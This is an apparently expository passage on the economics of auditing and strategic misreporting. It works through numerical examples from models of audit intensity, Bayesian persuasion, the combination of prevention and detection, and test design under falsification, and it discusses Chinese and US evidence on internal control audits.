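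Suppose the fine is four times the value of the benefit, so honesty again requires a 20% audit rate. An agency that can carry out 10 audits can deter lying if it receives 50 suspicious reports. If it receives 100, it can audit only 10% of them, and a liar can expect to gain half the value of the benefit.

The problem is harder when the agency has a fixed number of places to give to the highest scorers. The value of a lie then depends on what everyone else reports, and if the agency catches a liar, the next person in line gets the place. Finding the best policy can be computationally intractable even with four applicants. A simple alternative is to audit all the successful applicants at the same rate. Estornell and colleagues proved that the largest gain from lying under this rule exceeds the gain under the best policy by at most:

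1 − (1 + c)B ÷ k

Here k is the number of places, B is the number of audits, and c is the fine as a multiple of the value of a place. If the formula gives a negative number, the excess is zero. With 50 places and a fine of four times the value of a place, 10 audits are enough to remove the incentive to lie. With 5 audits, the simple rule could be worse than the best policy by up to half the value of a place.

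Checking whether a given policy leaves any incentive to lie can also be computationally intractable. There are fast methods for some common scoring formulas with a threshold, provided that the agency knows how applicants' characteristics are distributed. Without audits, the agency can make everyone honest only by ignoring what applicants report about themselves.

### When many people lie at once

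An audit policy that deters one person from lying may fail if many people lie at once. Suppose 40 of 100 people are entitled to a benefit, the agency can carry out 10 audits, and deterring lies requires auditing at least 20% of applicants. If only the 40 apply, the agency can audit 25% of them, so a single liar would expect to lose and honesty is an equilibrium. If all 100 apply, the agency can audit only 10%, so lying is worthwhile and this is also an equilibrium.

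Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, therefore judged each policy by the worst equilibrium it allows. In their model, higher reports bring higher payments, the principal commits to her audit policy in advance, and there are so many agents that no single report affects the totals. In the example, the agency would need capacity for more than 20 audits, so that it could check over a fifth of the applications even if everyone applied. If this threat keeps people honest, the agency will have to carry out only about 8 audits.

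Their main theorem gives a fast method for finding audit rates that are as close to optimal as the principal likes. Exactly optimal rates may not exist. In one example, agents lie if the audit rate is below 25% and tell the truth if it is above. At exactly 25% they are indifferent and might all lie, which would leave the principal with 0.25 units. At a slightly higher rate she gets almost 1.875 units. She should therefore aim a little above the rate the deterrence formula gives.

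Auditing enough to make reports truthful may also cost the principal more than it saves when most agents qualify for the highest payment anyway. She may then do better to let everyone claim that payment, although she learns nothing from their reports.

Das and colleagues found that a higher penalty never hurts a principal who can commit, because she can audit less without changing people's behaviour. In the inspection game she also audits less but is no better off, because the benefit of each audit only just covered its cost.

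### Choosing the score and the audits together

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the principal had to give a manipulable number less weight when gaming ability only added noise. Auditing may let her restore some of that weight. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) studied a principal who chooses the scoring formula, the penalty, and the audit rate for each item that people can fake.

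In the main example, a loan applicant falls short of the pass mark. He can reach it by earning a credential, which takes 0.6 units of effort, or by overstating his assets, which takes 0.2. If the lender catches him, he ends up 2 units worse off than if it had accepted him. At a 5% audit rate, the risk of being caught is equivalent to another 0.1 units of effort, which brings faking to 0.3, so he still fakes. At 40%, faking comes to 1.0, so he earns the credential. An audit rate of 20% would be enough to deter him, because the expected loss would then equal the 0.4 units of effort that faking saves.

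The more weight the lender puts on assets, the less an applicant has to overstate them to pass. If nothing else changed, doubling the weight would halve the cost of faking to 0.1 and raise the necessary audit rate to 25%. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that the scoring formula affects the audit problem only by changing how much people can save by faking. The lender can therefore work out the best audits for each formula and then compare the formulas. The theorem assumes that the cost of changing an item rises in proportion to the change, and that the chance of detection depends on which items people fake, not how much they exaggerate.

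Once the audit rate is high enough to stop people faking, raising it further can do harm, because audits sometimes accuse honest people and the extra audits only add false accusations. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of these accusations will prefer severe penalties and few audits. If that harm is taken into account, milder penalties and more audits are better.

Some faking may remain even under the best policy. People differ in how much they would lose if caught, and a lender that can set only one audit rate may find it too expensive to deter those with little to lose.

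### What the agent knows

In all these models, the audit policy can change what agents report but not what they know. Townsend's firm sees its own earnings, and a housing applicant knows his own history, no matter how often anyone audits them.

An audit may deter lies even if the principal learns nothing from it. Khalfan makes this point about a 2014 model by the economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman, in which agents are perfectly informed and the principal checks the highest report above a threshold. The threat of a check keeps agents honest, so the principal never learns anything new from the check. In Khalfan's own model, agents know less, and the principal can learn something new from inspections.

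The assumption suits a taxpayer who already knows his income, but is less suitable for a company that can see the audit policy before deciding which tests to run.

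## Why can a perfect audit leave the decision-maker with less information?

A company that expects thorough checks may choose a test that is easy to pass and then report the results honestly. In *Organizing Data Analytics*, Alonso and Câmara work out when this happens and find that a decision-maker can gain from auditing less, even if audits are free.

In their example, a business manager has developed a new product, and an executive at headquarters decides whether to adopt it. The executive wants to adopt it only if it is better than the existing product, but the manager wants it adopted either way, perhaps because that would raise his standing in the company. He can test the product on customers of his choosing. If it appeals mainly to people in cities, testing it only on urban customers will make it look good, and the executive will learn less than she would from a balanced sample.

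### How the model works

Events happen in this order:

1. The executive announces the audit intensity, λ (lambda). She can't change it later.
2. The manager designs a test, and the executive sees the design.
3. The manager runs the test. Only he sees the result, and he also finds out what it would cost him to falsify it. The cost might be the work of doctoring records, a punishment or a dislike of lying.
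4. He reports the true result, or pays the cost and reports a different one.
5. With probability λ the audit succeeds and the executive sees the true result. Otherwise she has only the report.
6. She updates her beliefs using Bayes' rule and decides whether to adopt the product.

An audit shows the test result, not whether the product is good. If a bad product passed an easy test, the audit will confirm the pass. The executive can therefore never learn more from an audit than from seeing the test result herself.

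In one of Alonso and Câmara's numerical examples, the new product has a 1/4 chance of being good. The company gains 0.25 units by adopting a good product and loses 0.75 by adopting a bad one, compared with keeping the existing product. The executive should therefore adopt only if she is at least 75% sure that the new product is good. Without a test, she would keep the existing product.

In a group of 324 such products, 81 would be good and 243 bad. An executive who knew which were which would adopt only the 81 good ones and gain 20.25 units, or 0.0625 per product averaged over all 324. This is the most any test could be worth to her.

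### When the test is fixed

Suppose headquarters requires a test that always reveals whether a product is good. If every audit succeeds, the manager has no reason to falsify the result, and the executive gains the full 0.0625 per product. If only half succeed, the manager will sometimes report a fail as a pass, and the executive's gain drops to 0.031 with the falsification costs used later in this example.

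If the test is fixed, more auditing can only add to the information that reaches the executive. Audits are free in this model, so in that case she should choose λ = 1.

### The weakest test that still persuades

The answer changes when the manager chooses the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied people who choose what information to produce but must report it truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge will convict if she is at least 50% sure. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must by law disclose whatever he finds.

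If the prosecutor investigated nothing, the judge would acquit everyone. If his investigations always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 defendants out of 100. He does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result means that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

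The prosecutor's investigation never clears a guilty defendant, because that would lose him a conviction and make his incriminating results less convincing. When the judge convicts, she is exactly 50% sure of guilt, which leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she were more sure, he could incriminate a few more innocent people and she would still convict. The investigation is therefore worthless to her, because she is right in 70 cases out of 100 with it and would be right in just as many if she acquitted everyone.

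Economists have tested this theory in several laboratory experiments, but *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes the evidence from outside the laboratory as "quite sparse".

A perfect audit puts the product manager in the prosecutor's position, because the executive can believe whatever he reports. His best test passes every good product, and as many bad ones as it can while a pass still persuades her. The false-pass rate of this test is the odds that a product is good before the test, divided by the odds the executive requires:

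false-pass rate = (1/4 ÷ 3/4) ÷ (3/4 ÷ 1/4) = 1/3 ÷ 3 = 1/9

All 81 good products pass, and so do 27 of the 243 bad ones. Since 81 of the 108 passes are good, a pass raises the executive's belief that a product is good from 25% to exactly 75%. She adopts all 108, gaining 20.25 units from the good products and losing 20.25 on the bad ones. She is therefore no better off than if there had been no test, even though every report is honest.

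### Why fewer audits lead to a better test

Suppose that audits succeed only some of the time and the test still has a false-pass rate of 1/9. If the executive adopted products after unaudited passes, the manager would sometimes report a fail as a pass. These false reports would bring the share of good products among these passes below 75%, and the executive would do better to refuse. She therefore adopts a product only if an audit confirms the pass. This is Alonso and Câmara's credible scepticism, which does not require her to commit in advance to refusing unaudited passes.

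A stricter test can win back some of her trust. She can accept up to 27 bad products among the 108 reported passes, whether the test passed them by mistake or the manager falsified their results. If the test passes fewer bad products, there is room for some false reports. Let α (alpha) be the test's false-pass rate and t the share of fails that the manager falsifies. Then:

α + (1 − α)t = 1/9

A perfect test (α = 0) lets the manager falsify one fail in nine. The total is always 1/9 because whoever designs the test, like the prosecutor, gains nothing by making a pass more convincing than necessary.

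How often the manager falsifies depends on τ (tau), the probability that the executive adopts a product after an unaudited pass. A false report leads to adoption only if the audit fails and the executive then says yes, which happens with probability (1 − λ)τ. In the example, adoption is worth 1 to the manager, and his cost of falsifying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. He falsifies whenever the cost is below (1 − λ)τ, so t = (1 − λ)τ. The executive is indifferent after an unaudited pass, so she is willing to adopt only some of these products. In equilibrium, she adopts just often enough to keep 75% of reported passes good.

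The example also splits the work between two people. A colleague who is just as keen on the product designs the test, while the manager runs it and bears any cost of falsifying the result. The designer therefore cares only about the chance of adoption:

chance of adoption = λ × P(true pass) + (1 − λ)τ × P(reported pass)

The first term covers products whose audits succeed and the second covers the rest. The manager always reports a pass for 108 of the 324 products, or 1/3 of them, and (1 − λ)τ is the same as t. Using the equation for α and t to work out the probability of a true pass gives:

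chance of adoption = λ × (1 − 2 ÷ [3(1 − t)]) + t ÷ 3

The 1/9 test passes 27 bad products, and the executive adopts the 27λ whose audits succeed, because the audit confirms the pass. If the designer switches to a perfect test, he loses those adoptions, but the executive adopts 12 products after unaudited passes, when before she adopted none. At λ = 0.4 he loses about 11 adoptions and gains 12, so the perfect test is better for him. At λ = 0.8 he loses about 22 and gains 12, so the 1/9 test is better. More auditing makes a weak test more attractive to him because the executive adopts more of the bad products that pass it.

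The designer can also choose a test between these two. Adoption is most likely when t = 1 − √(2λ), capped at 1/9, where the test is already perfect. Once λ reaches 1/2, the best t is zero.

The executive gains only when an audit succeeds, because an unaudited pass leaves her indifferent. Her average gain per product is the belief she requires minus her initial belief, or 1/2, multiplied by λ and by the odds that the manager falsifies a fail:

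gain = 1/2 × λ × t ÷ (1 − t)

| Audit intensity λ | False-pass rate of the chosen test | Fails the manager falsifies | Unaudited passes the executive adopts | Her gain | Her gain if the test had to be perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 11.1% | 13.9% | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.395 | 0% | 11.1% | 18.4% | 0.0247 | 0.0247 |
| 0.45 | 6.3% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 0.0122 | 0.0281 |
| 0.50 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.0313 |
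| 0.75 | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.0469 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 0% | – | 0 | 0.0625 |

While the designer chooses a perfect test, the executive's gain is λ ÷ 16 per product, so more auditing helps her. This lasts until λ reaches 32/81 (about 0.395), where her gain peaks at about 0.025, or about 40% of what she would gain from full information. At higher λ, the test gets worse so quickly that her gain falls to zero by λ = 0.5.

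At the best audit intensity, the executive adopts on average 41 of the 81 good products and 3 of the 243 bad ones. With a perfect audit, she would adopt all 81 good products but also 27 bad ones. Each bad product costs her as much as three good ones bring in, so she does better with less auditing, even though she turns away about half of the good products.

She is also better informed, whatever she stands to gain or lose. As under a perfect audit, a reported fail means that the product is bad, and an unaudited pass means that it is 75% likely to be good. But she now also learns for certain whether the product is good whenever an audit of a pass succeeds.

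At λ = 0.395, a quarter of the reported passes are false. When λ is 0.5 or higher, none are false, but the reports are worthless. Abolishing audits is no better. The designer would then choose a perfect test, but the executive would never find out which reported passes were false.

The figure of 0.395 depends on how falsification costs are distributed, but Alonso and Câmara also proved more general results. When the executive has two options, more auditing never leads the designer to choose a more informative test, whatever the distribution of costs. The best audit is imperfect whenever some lower audit intensity would make the designer strictly prefer a better test to the weakest persuasive one. If different people design and report the test, the best audit is imperfect as long as very low falsification costs are reasonably likely.

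### What the result depends on

The designer in this model can choose any test at no cost. If the principal can set even a minimum standard for the test, a perfect audit may be the better policy. Suppose headquarters bans tests with a false-pass rate above 5%. With a perfect audit, the designer will choose a 5% test and the executive will gain 0.034 per product, compared with 0.025 under the best imperfect audit. The perfect audit is better for any limit below about 6.7%. The Environment Agency sets rules for how water companies must sample their wastewater, so under this model it has little reason to audit them less.

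The executive also has to see how the designer set up the test. If she couldn't, he would choose a test that every product passes. She would expect this and adopt nothing, and changing the audit intensity would make no difference.

The decision-maker may not need to see every detail. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a receiver who sees how often each result occurs but not the test behind it. Not seeing the test can make persuasion impossible in markets where sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling. It matters less with someone like the product manager, who wants every product adopted, because secretly changing the test while keeping the same number of passes would win him no more adoptions.

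Another risk is that companies can run further tests later and keep quiet about bad results. This can happen even with medical trials, which Kamenica and Gentzkow gave as a clear case of commitment because researchers have to register the design before they enrol patients. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to submit results to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9% of the trials met the one-year deadline.

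In Dai and colleagues' model, the first test and its result are public, but the sender may then run more tests in private and reveal only the results he likes. When the decision-maker has two options, as in the product example under a perfect audit, these extra tests need not change anything. If the product passes the first test, the manager already has what he wants, and if it fails, everyone knows that it is bad.

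Suppose instead that an investor can put in 0, 2 or 3 units, and needs to be at least 1/3 sure of a project to invest 2 and at least 2/3 sure to invest 3. If she starts out less than 1/3 sure, the sender's best public test either rules the project out or leaves her exactly 1/3 sure. He would then like to run a second test in secret and reveal it only if it proves the project good. If she doesn't know how many tests he could have run, she may take his silence as a bad sign. Dai and colleagues show that, with enough of this uncertainty, he can't do as well as a sender who can rule out further tests.

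If the designer wanted what the executive wants, he would choose a perfect test, and she should audit perfectly to stop the manager falsifying the result. Alonso and Câmara doubt that companies can simply hand the design to neutral data scientists, and cite reports by the consultancy McKinsey that analysts who work apart from the business often lack the knowledge they need. A somewhat less biased designer may not help, because Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce the amount of information communicated.

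Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, considered a sender who runs a public test and can misreport the result without being audited or penalised. If he wants the product adopted whether or not it is good, his reports carry no information. But some senders whose preferences depend on whether the product is good choose a more informative test than they would if everyone had to believe their reports.

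The executive must also be able to commit to an imperfect audit. At λ = 0.395 the designer chooses a perfect test. She would then like to raise λ to 1, which would lift her gain from 0.025 to 0.0625. If he expects this, he will choose the 1/9 test and she will gain nothing. This is the opposite of the regulator's problem in the inspection game, which was that she couldn't promise to audit enough. Alonso and Câmara suggest that the executive could fix the audit's resources at the outset, so that she can't add more in response to the test or the report. A small audit team that is hard to expand could therefore be an advantage.

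Checking the product itself instead of the test result may not solve her problem. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models receivers who can pay to learn the truth directly and a sender who must pay for the information he makes public. When checking gets cheaper, the sender may stop providing information and leave the receivers to find out for themselves. In some cases the receivers check more often but still end up less well informed and worse off, and the sender loses as well. This depends partly on the cost of public information. Lukyanov and Safaryan note that in an earlier model, where providing information costs the sender nothing, cheaper checking never hurts a receiver who has only two options.

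Alonso and Câmara's result can fail when there are more than two options. Suppose the executive can expand a business, leave it as it is or scale it down. With a perfect audit, the designer may choose a test that leads her either to expand or to scale down. With less auditing, he may switch to a less informative test that leads her either to expand or to change nothing. She can prevent this switch if she can rule out the middle option in advance.

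In the numerical example, the manager bears the cost of falsifying whether or not he is caught. That is realistic for the effort of doctoring records, but he would pay a fine only if an audit caught him. Alonso and Câmara found that their main results still hold when the penalty depends on being caught, but under stricter conditions.

The numbers in the example don't meet those conditions. If the fine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the designer chooses the 1/9 test at every audit intensity, and the executive never gains from less auditing. Cutting audits still reduces what the designer loses by choosing a better test, but it also makes the manager less afraid of the fine. The executive then has to refuse more unaudited passes, and the designer's gain from a better test shrinks as fast as his loss. Less auditing would help her only if the largest possible fine were more than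 twice what adoption is worth to the manager.

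## How should prevention, auditing and the division of tasks be combined?

In the product example, the executive could choose only how much to audit, and she could gain at most about 0.025 units per product. In *Organizing Data Analytics*, Alonso and Câmara also let her choose how hard it is to falsify a result. She can then double her gain to 0.05 units, which is 80% of the value of full information.

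Under the best policy, audits succeed 80% of the time. Falsifying a result takes the manager no effort with probability 1/9, and otherwise takes too much effort to be worthwhile. For example, a records system might lock most test results as soon as they come in but leave one in nine open to editing, without the executive knowing which.

The audit intensity comes from a simple formula that depends only on how sure the executive needs to be before she adopts a product:

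λ = 1 ÷ (2 − required belief) = 1 ÷ (2 − 3/4) = 0.8

The 1/9 is the false-pass rate of the weakest test that would persuade her under a perfect audit. A cost of 0.2 is enough to block the other falsifications, because adoption is worth 1 to the manager and a false report escapes the audit only 20% of the time.

### Counting the passes

Under this policy the designer chooses a perfect test. Of the 324 products, 81 are good and 243 are bad, and on average the results are:

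| | Good products | Bad products |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 81 | 0 |
| Manager reports a pass | 81 | 27 |
| Reported pass, audit succeeds | 64.8 | 21.6 |
| Reported pass, audit fails | 16.2 | 5.4 |
| Executive adopts | 81 | 5.4 |

When an audit succeeds, the executive adopts the good products and refuses the bad ones. Of the passes she can't verify, 75% are good, so she is willing to adopt them all. She gains 20.25 units from the 81 good products and loses 4.05 on the 5.4 bad ones, for a net gain of 16.2, or 0.05 per product.

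All of this gain comes from catching lies. If she adopted all 108 products with reported passes, she would break even. The audits stop her from adopting 21.6 bad products and save her 0.75 units on each, which accounts for the full gain of 16.2 units.

The designer gets 86.4 adoptions from the perfect test. If he switched to the 1/9 test, 108 products would genuinely pass. But the manager could still freely falsify one fail in nine, and these false reports, added to the test's own mistakes, would bring the share of good products among unaudited passes below 75%. The executive would then adopt only the passes that an audit confirmed, which is 80% of 108, or 86.4 again, so the designer would gain nothing by weakening the test. A test between these two would also lose him the unaudited adoptions, and fewer than 108 products would genuinely pass it, so he would get fewer than 86.4 adoptions.

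This tie explains the figure of 0.8. With more auditing, the 1/9 test would bring more adoptions than the perfect test. A cautious executive would set the auditing intensity slightly below 0.8, so that the designer strictly prefers the perfect test.

She couldn't audit this much when the manager's cost of falsifying was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she had adopted more unaudited passes, the manager would have found falsifying worthwhile more often, so she had to refuse many of them. At an audit intensity of 0.8, a perfect test would have given the designer only 12 adoptions from unaudited passes. Under the new policy it gives him 21.6, because she can adopt all of these products without encouraging more falsification. The manager already falsifies whenever it is free, and at other times the cost is too high.

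### Substitutes for stopping lies, complements for getting information

Prevention and detection are substitutes if the aim is to stop falsification. A company with perfect audits gains nothing from adding prevention, because lying is already pointless. The reverse is also true, because perfect prevention makes lying impossible.

They become complements when the aim is to get the designer to choose a good test. The executive's gain is still:

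gain = 1/2 × λ × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the share of fails that the manager falsifies. The audit intensity multiplies the term that contains t, so an increase in either is worth more when the other is higher. If nobody can falsify results, t is zero and audits are worthless, because the designer chooses the 1/9 test. Without audits, the designer can't tell false passes from true ones.

With the audit intensity at 0.8, the result depends on how large a gap she leaves in prevention:

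| Results the manager can falsify for free | False-pass rate of the chosen test | Executive's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 0 |
| 1 in 20 | 6.4% | 0.021 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.2% | 0.044 |
| 1 in 9 | 0% | 0.050 |
| 1 in 8 | 11.1% | 0 |

An executive who is unsure about the size of the gap should err on the side of making it too small. She loses little if it is slightly too small, but everything if it is slightly too large. If the manager can falsify one result in eight, only 73% of unaudited passes will be good even with a perfect test. She will then refuse them all, and the designer will have no reason to choose a good test.

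Alonso and Câmara found that many other distributions of falsification costs give the same gain as making falsification either free or blocked, as long as low costs are common enough. In the all-or-nothing version, though, the manager never incurs a cost, which matters if a company would otherwise have to compensate staff for the burden.

The joint policy also works when the manager pays a fine only if an audit catches him. When such a fine was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, cutting audits alone didn't help the executive. If she can also choose the fines, she can return to the 80% audit, with no fine in one case out of nine and a fine of at least 0.25 in the rest.

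### Two audits that don't share their findings

A company would find it hard to build a records system with a gap of exactly the right size. Alonso and Câmara suggest using two audits instead. The manager can freely falsify any result, but internal auditors then find the true result with probability 8/9 and correct the report if it is false. External auditors, who don't know what the internal auditors corrected, then carry out a second audit with a success rate of 80%.

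Since the manager loses nothing by lying and lying sometimes works, the manager reports all 324 products as passes. The internal audit corrects 216 of the 243 false reports. That leaves 81 true passes and 27 false ones, as before, and the results of the external audit and the executive's decisions are also unchanged.

The executive must not see what the internal audit found. If she did, she would trust every pass it had verified, and the designer could get those products adopted with a test that was only just persuasive. All the other reports would be passes, whatever the test had found, so she would ignore them unless the external audit succeeded. A better test would earn the designer no extra trust, so he would choose the 1/9 test and she would gain nothing. When the internal findings are secret, she can't tell verified passes from unverified ones, and 75% of all passes are good only if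 the test is perfect.

The internal audit has to succeed more often for less promising products. It would need to succeed 67% of the time for a product with a 1/2 chance of being good, and 96% of the time for one with a 1/10 chance. The external audit's success rate is 80% in both cases.

### Compulsory internal control audits in China

Alonso and Câmara connect this secrecy to a debate in accounting about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. Some countries require an auditor to examine these controls and publish any weaknesses.

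China introduced mandatory internal control audits in stages. State-owned companies on the main stock exchange boards had to comply from 2012. Private companies followed in 2013 if they had a market value above 5 billion yuan and average profits above 30 million yuan. In *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Lennox and Wu (2022) used this staggered introduction to study how the audits affected audit adjustments and material misstatements. Audit adjustments are corrections to a company's draft accounts that result from the auditor's work, and material misstatements are serious errors in the accounts.

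Audit adjustments fell significantly after the audits became compulsory, and this fall was associated with a significant rise in misstatements. Misstatements decreased significantly among companies whose adjustments did not fall. The two effects cancelled out, so financial reporting did not improve on average. Lennox and Wu argue that having to publish weaknesses worsened conflicts between auditors and clients, which made auditors less likely to find and correct errors.

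Alonso and Câmara cite this as evidence that compulsory disclosure can significantly reduce the quality of information. The average effect was about zero, however, so this describes only some of the companies. The comparison between the two groups is also weaker evidence than the staggered introduction of the rules, because companies whose adjustments fell may have differed from the others in ways that affected their errors. The rules introduced audits and disclosure together, so the study can't show what secret audits would have done.

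The mechanism also differs. In China, disclosure seems to have damaged a working relationship, whereas in the model it removes the designer's reason to choose a good test. Deng and Wen (2024), in *The Role of Internal Control Disclosure in Financial Reporting Precision*, come closer to the model. In their theory, disclosing the state of internal controls directly gives the market more information but makes financial reporting less precise, and audited reports may become less informative as a result.

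A US study suggests that some companies can do without these audits. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2024) compared companies that became exempt because of low revenue with companies just above the revenue limit. They found no evidence that the exempt companies' controls or accounts got worse. However, finding no decline is not evidence for the model's prediction that less control can improve information.

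### Who should design the test?

In the product example, a colleague who is as keen on the product as the manager designs the test. Dividing the work between them helps the executive, even though they have the same bias, because only one of them bears the burden of falsifying results.

A manager who both designs the test and reports its result knows that he may later have to lie to cover up a fail. A stricter test produces more fails, so he chooses a weaker one to save himself the trouble of lying. A separate designer doesn't face this trouble and is more willing to choose a strict test.

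The difference is substantial when the cost of falsifying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1:

| Who does the work | Audit intensity | False-pass rate of the chosen test | Executive's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, best audit | 0.29 | 0% | 0.018 |
| One person, same audit as for two people | 0.395 | 6.0% | 0.011 |
| Two people, best audit | 0.395 | 0% | 0.025 |

Under the joint policy, the division of tasks makes no difference. The manager falsifies results only when doing so is free, so a designer has no falsification cost to avoid. Separating the tasks is therefore most useful to a company that has little control over the cost of falsification.

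Alonso and Câmara compare separation to the central analytics teams at some large companies. These teams often employ "translators", who come from the business units and help data scientists design tests. The translators know the business, but their careers may depend on its success, so Alonso and Câmara model them as having the manager's bias.

With an unbiased designer, strict control leads to a perfect audit, which gives the executive the full 0.0625. With a biased designer, it gives her nothing. The joint policy gives her 0.05 either way, so she should choose strict control only if she is more than 80% sure that the designer is unbiased.

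Minimum standards for tests also help here. If headquarters bans false-pass rates above 5%, the executive should combine the ban with the one-in-nine gap instead of a perfect audit, which would give her a gain of only 0.034. Under the ban, the designer's best alternative to a perfect test is the 5% test, which brings him fewer adoptions than the 1/9 test. She can therefore raise the audit intensity to about 0.90 before he abandons the perfect test, and her gain rises to 0.056.

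### Can a company follow this advice?

The executive will again be tempted to audit fully once the designer has chosen a perfect test, because that would raise her gain from 0.05 to 0.0625. Fixing the audit's resources in advance, as Alonso and Câmara suggest, would stop her from doing so.

That helps less under the two-audit scheme. The internal auditors already know which reports they verified, so the executive can find out by asking them, without any extra resources. Alonso and Câmara call for internal firewalls between the audit teams, but these have to withstand pressure from the head of the company.

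A more serious problem is that the policy depends on staff lying. In the model, a false report does harm only if it leads to a bad decision, but a real one may also break the law, damage trust among colleagues or teach staff that falsifying records is normal. The executive's total gain is 16.2 units and the manager sends 27 false reports, so other harms of more than 0.6 units per false report would make the policy worse than having no test. Under the two-audit scheme the manager lies about all 243 bad products, so harms of about 0.07 units per lie would cancel the gain. Alonso and Câmara choose the version of the policy that costs the manager least, but they don't count these wider harms.

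The law may also rule the policy out. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to maintain internal controls over their financial reporting, so they can't deliberately leave gaps in those controls. Cunningham (2025), in testimony to the House of Representatives, criticised the Act for giving audits of internal controls the same status as audits of the accounts. He pointed out that a company can have weak controls and accurate accounts, or strong controls and misstatements. But his criticism concerns how much auditing the law should require, and doesn't justify inviting staff to falsify records. The model suits internal decisions such as product trials better than accounts or safety records.

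Even for product trials, the executive may not be able to control how strongly managers are deterred from lying as precisely as the model assumes. Some people won't falsify a result even when it is easy. If half of a company's managers would never lie and she can't tell which, she needs to leave two results in nine open to falsification instead of one. If she underestimates how many are willing to lie, she will leave too many results open and may gain nothing.

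### When the executive has a third option

The 2021 version of *Organizing Data Analytics* explains why less auditing can backfire when the executive can also scale a business down. Suppose she will expand a business only if she is at least 75% sure it is good, and will scale it down if she is less than 15% sure. She starts out 25% sure.

Under a perfect audit, the designer chooses mainly between a tough test and a milder one. Under the tough test, the decision-maker expands a third of businesses and scales down the rest. Under the milder test, she expands only a sixth but leaves the rest alone. If each business expanded is worth 1 to the designer and each one scaled down is worth 0, he will choose the tough test as long as each one left alone is worth less than 0.2.

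With less auditing, the person who designs the test may switch to a milder one. A manager whose business faces cuts has more to gain from lying than one whose business will be left alone, so a tough test leads to more falsification and its results become harder to believe. The executive may therefore do better with a perfect audit. In some cases she should also let the same person design the test and report its results, if having to pay for cover-ups would keep him from choosing the milder test.

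If she can also adjust prevention, the policy of 80% audits and a one-in-nine gap is still the best, as long as the designer would choose the tough test under perfect control. If he wouldn't, she has to rule out the middle option in advance, and that commitment may be hard to keep if leaving the business alone looks sensible later.

### Other sources of information

The model also leaves out second opinions and competition between managers, which Alonso and Câmara leave for future work. These omissions matter because many executives can hire an outside firm to run a trial or ask a rival manager for evidence. A rival who wants the money for his own product has a reason to run the balanced customer test that the first manager avoided. An independent trial can also show whether the product is good, which an audit can't. But a designer who expects such a trial may change his own test, so the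 80% audit and the one-in-nine gap might no longer be the best policy.

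## Do other models also find that some manipulation helps the decision-maker?

Some manipulation also helps the decision-maker in several other models, but only one of them works in much the same way as Alonso and Câmara's, in which distrust leads the designer to choose a better test. In the others, manipulation helps because the right people do it.

### A less independent central bank

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, describe a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible in his country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm's profit depends on which it is:

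| | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large investment | +1 | −1 |
| Small investment | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| No investment | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes the large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, and invests nothing if it is less than 25% sure. The leader orders a report from the central bank and announces its methods. The bank carries out the report as announced with some probability, which Lipnowski and colleagues call the bank's credibility. Otherwise the leader dictates the result, and the firm can't tell that he did.

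Imagine 120 such countries, 60 of them with good economies. If every bank is independent, the leaders do best with a report that gives a favourable result for 45 of the good economies and 15 of the bad ones. A favourable result makes the firm exactly 75% sure that the economy is good, so it makes the large investment. An unfavourable result leaves it 25% sure, which is just enough for the small investment. The firm earns 30 units in total, the same as if it made the small investment everywhere without any reports.

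Now suppose that the leaders dictate a third of the results. They would always dictate favourable ones, so with the same report only 62.5% of favourable results would come from good economies, and the firm would no longer make large investments. The leaders therefore order a report that always reveals the truth. Favourable results then come from all 60 good economies and from the 20 bad ones where the leader interferes, so 75% of them again come from good economies. The firm invests nothing in the 40 countries with unfavourable results. It earns 40 units instead of 30, because the leaders have to reveal more bad economies for the firm to believe the favourable results.

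The gain exists only within a narrow range of credibility. The firm earns 30 units when credibility is 75% or higher. As credibility falls from 75% to two-thirds, profit rises steadily to 40 units. Below two-thirds, profit drops straight back to 30, because the firm won't make a large investment even after seeing a report designed to reveal the truth.

The result also requires that a fully credible leader would hide some bad news. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor hides none, because every result that fails to incriminate a defendant proves the defendant innocent, so weakening the prosecutor's credibility wouldn't help the judge. Like the judge, the executive in the product example had only two options, but she gained from imperfect control because successful audits showed her which passes were false. The firm, by contrast, never learns which reports the leader dictated.

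### A bar that only the qualified will cheat to clear

The principal can also gain from manipulation when she designs the test herself. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use the example of a regulator who tests car emissions and a manufacturer who can secretly make a car look cleaner during the test.

Suppose there are 500 car models. Their true margins, meaning how far their emissions are below the legal limit, are spread evenly from −3 to 2, so 200 models comply and 300 don't. Approval is worth 1 unit to the manufacturer. Improving a car's apparent margin by a distance d costs:

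K × d ÷ (1 + d)

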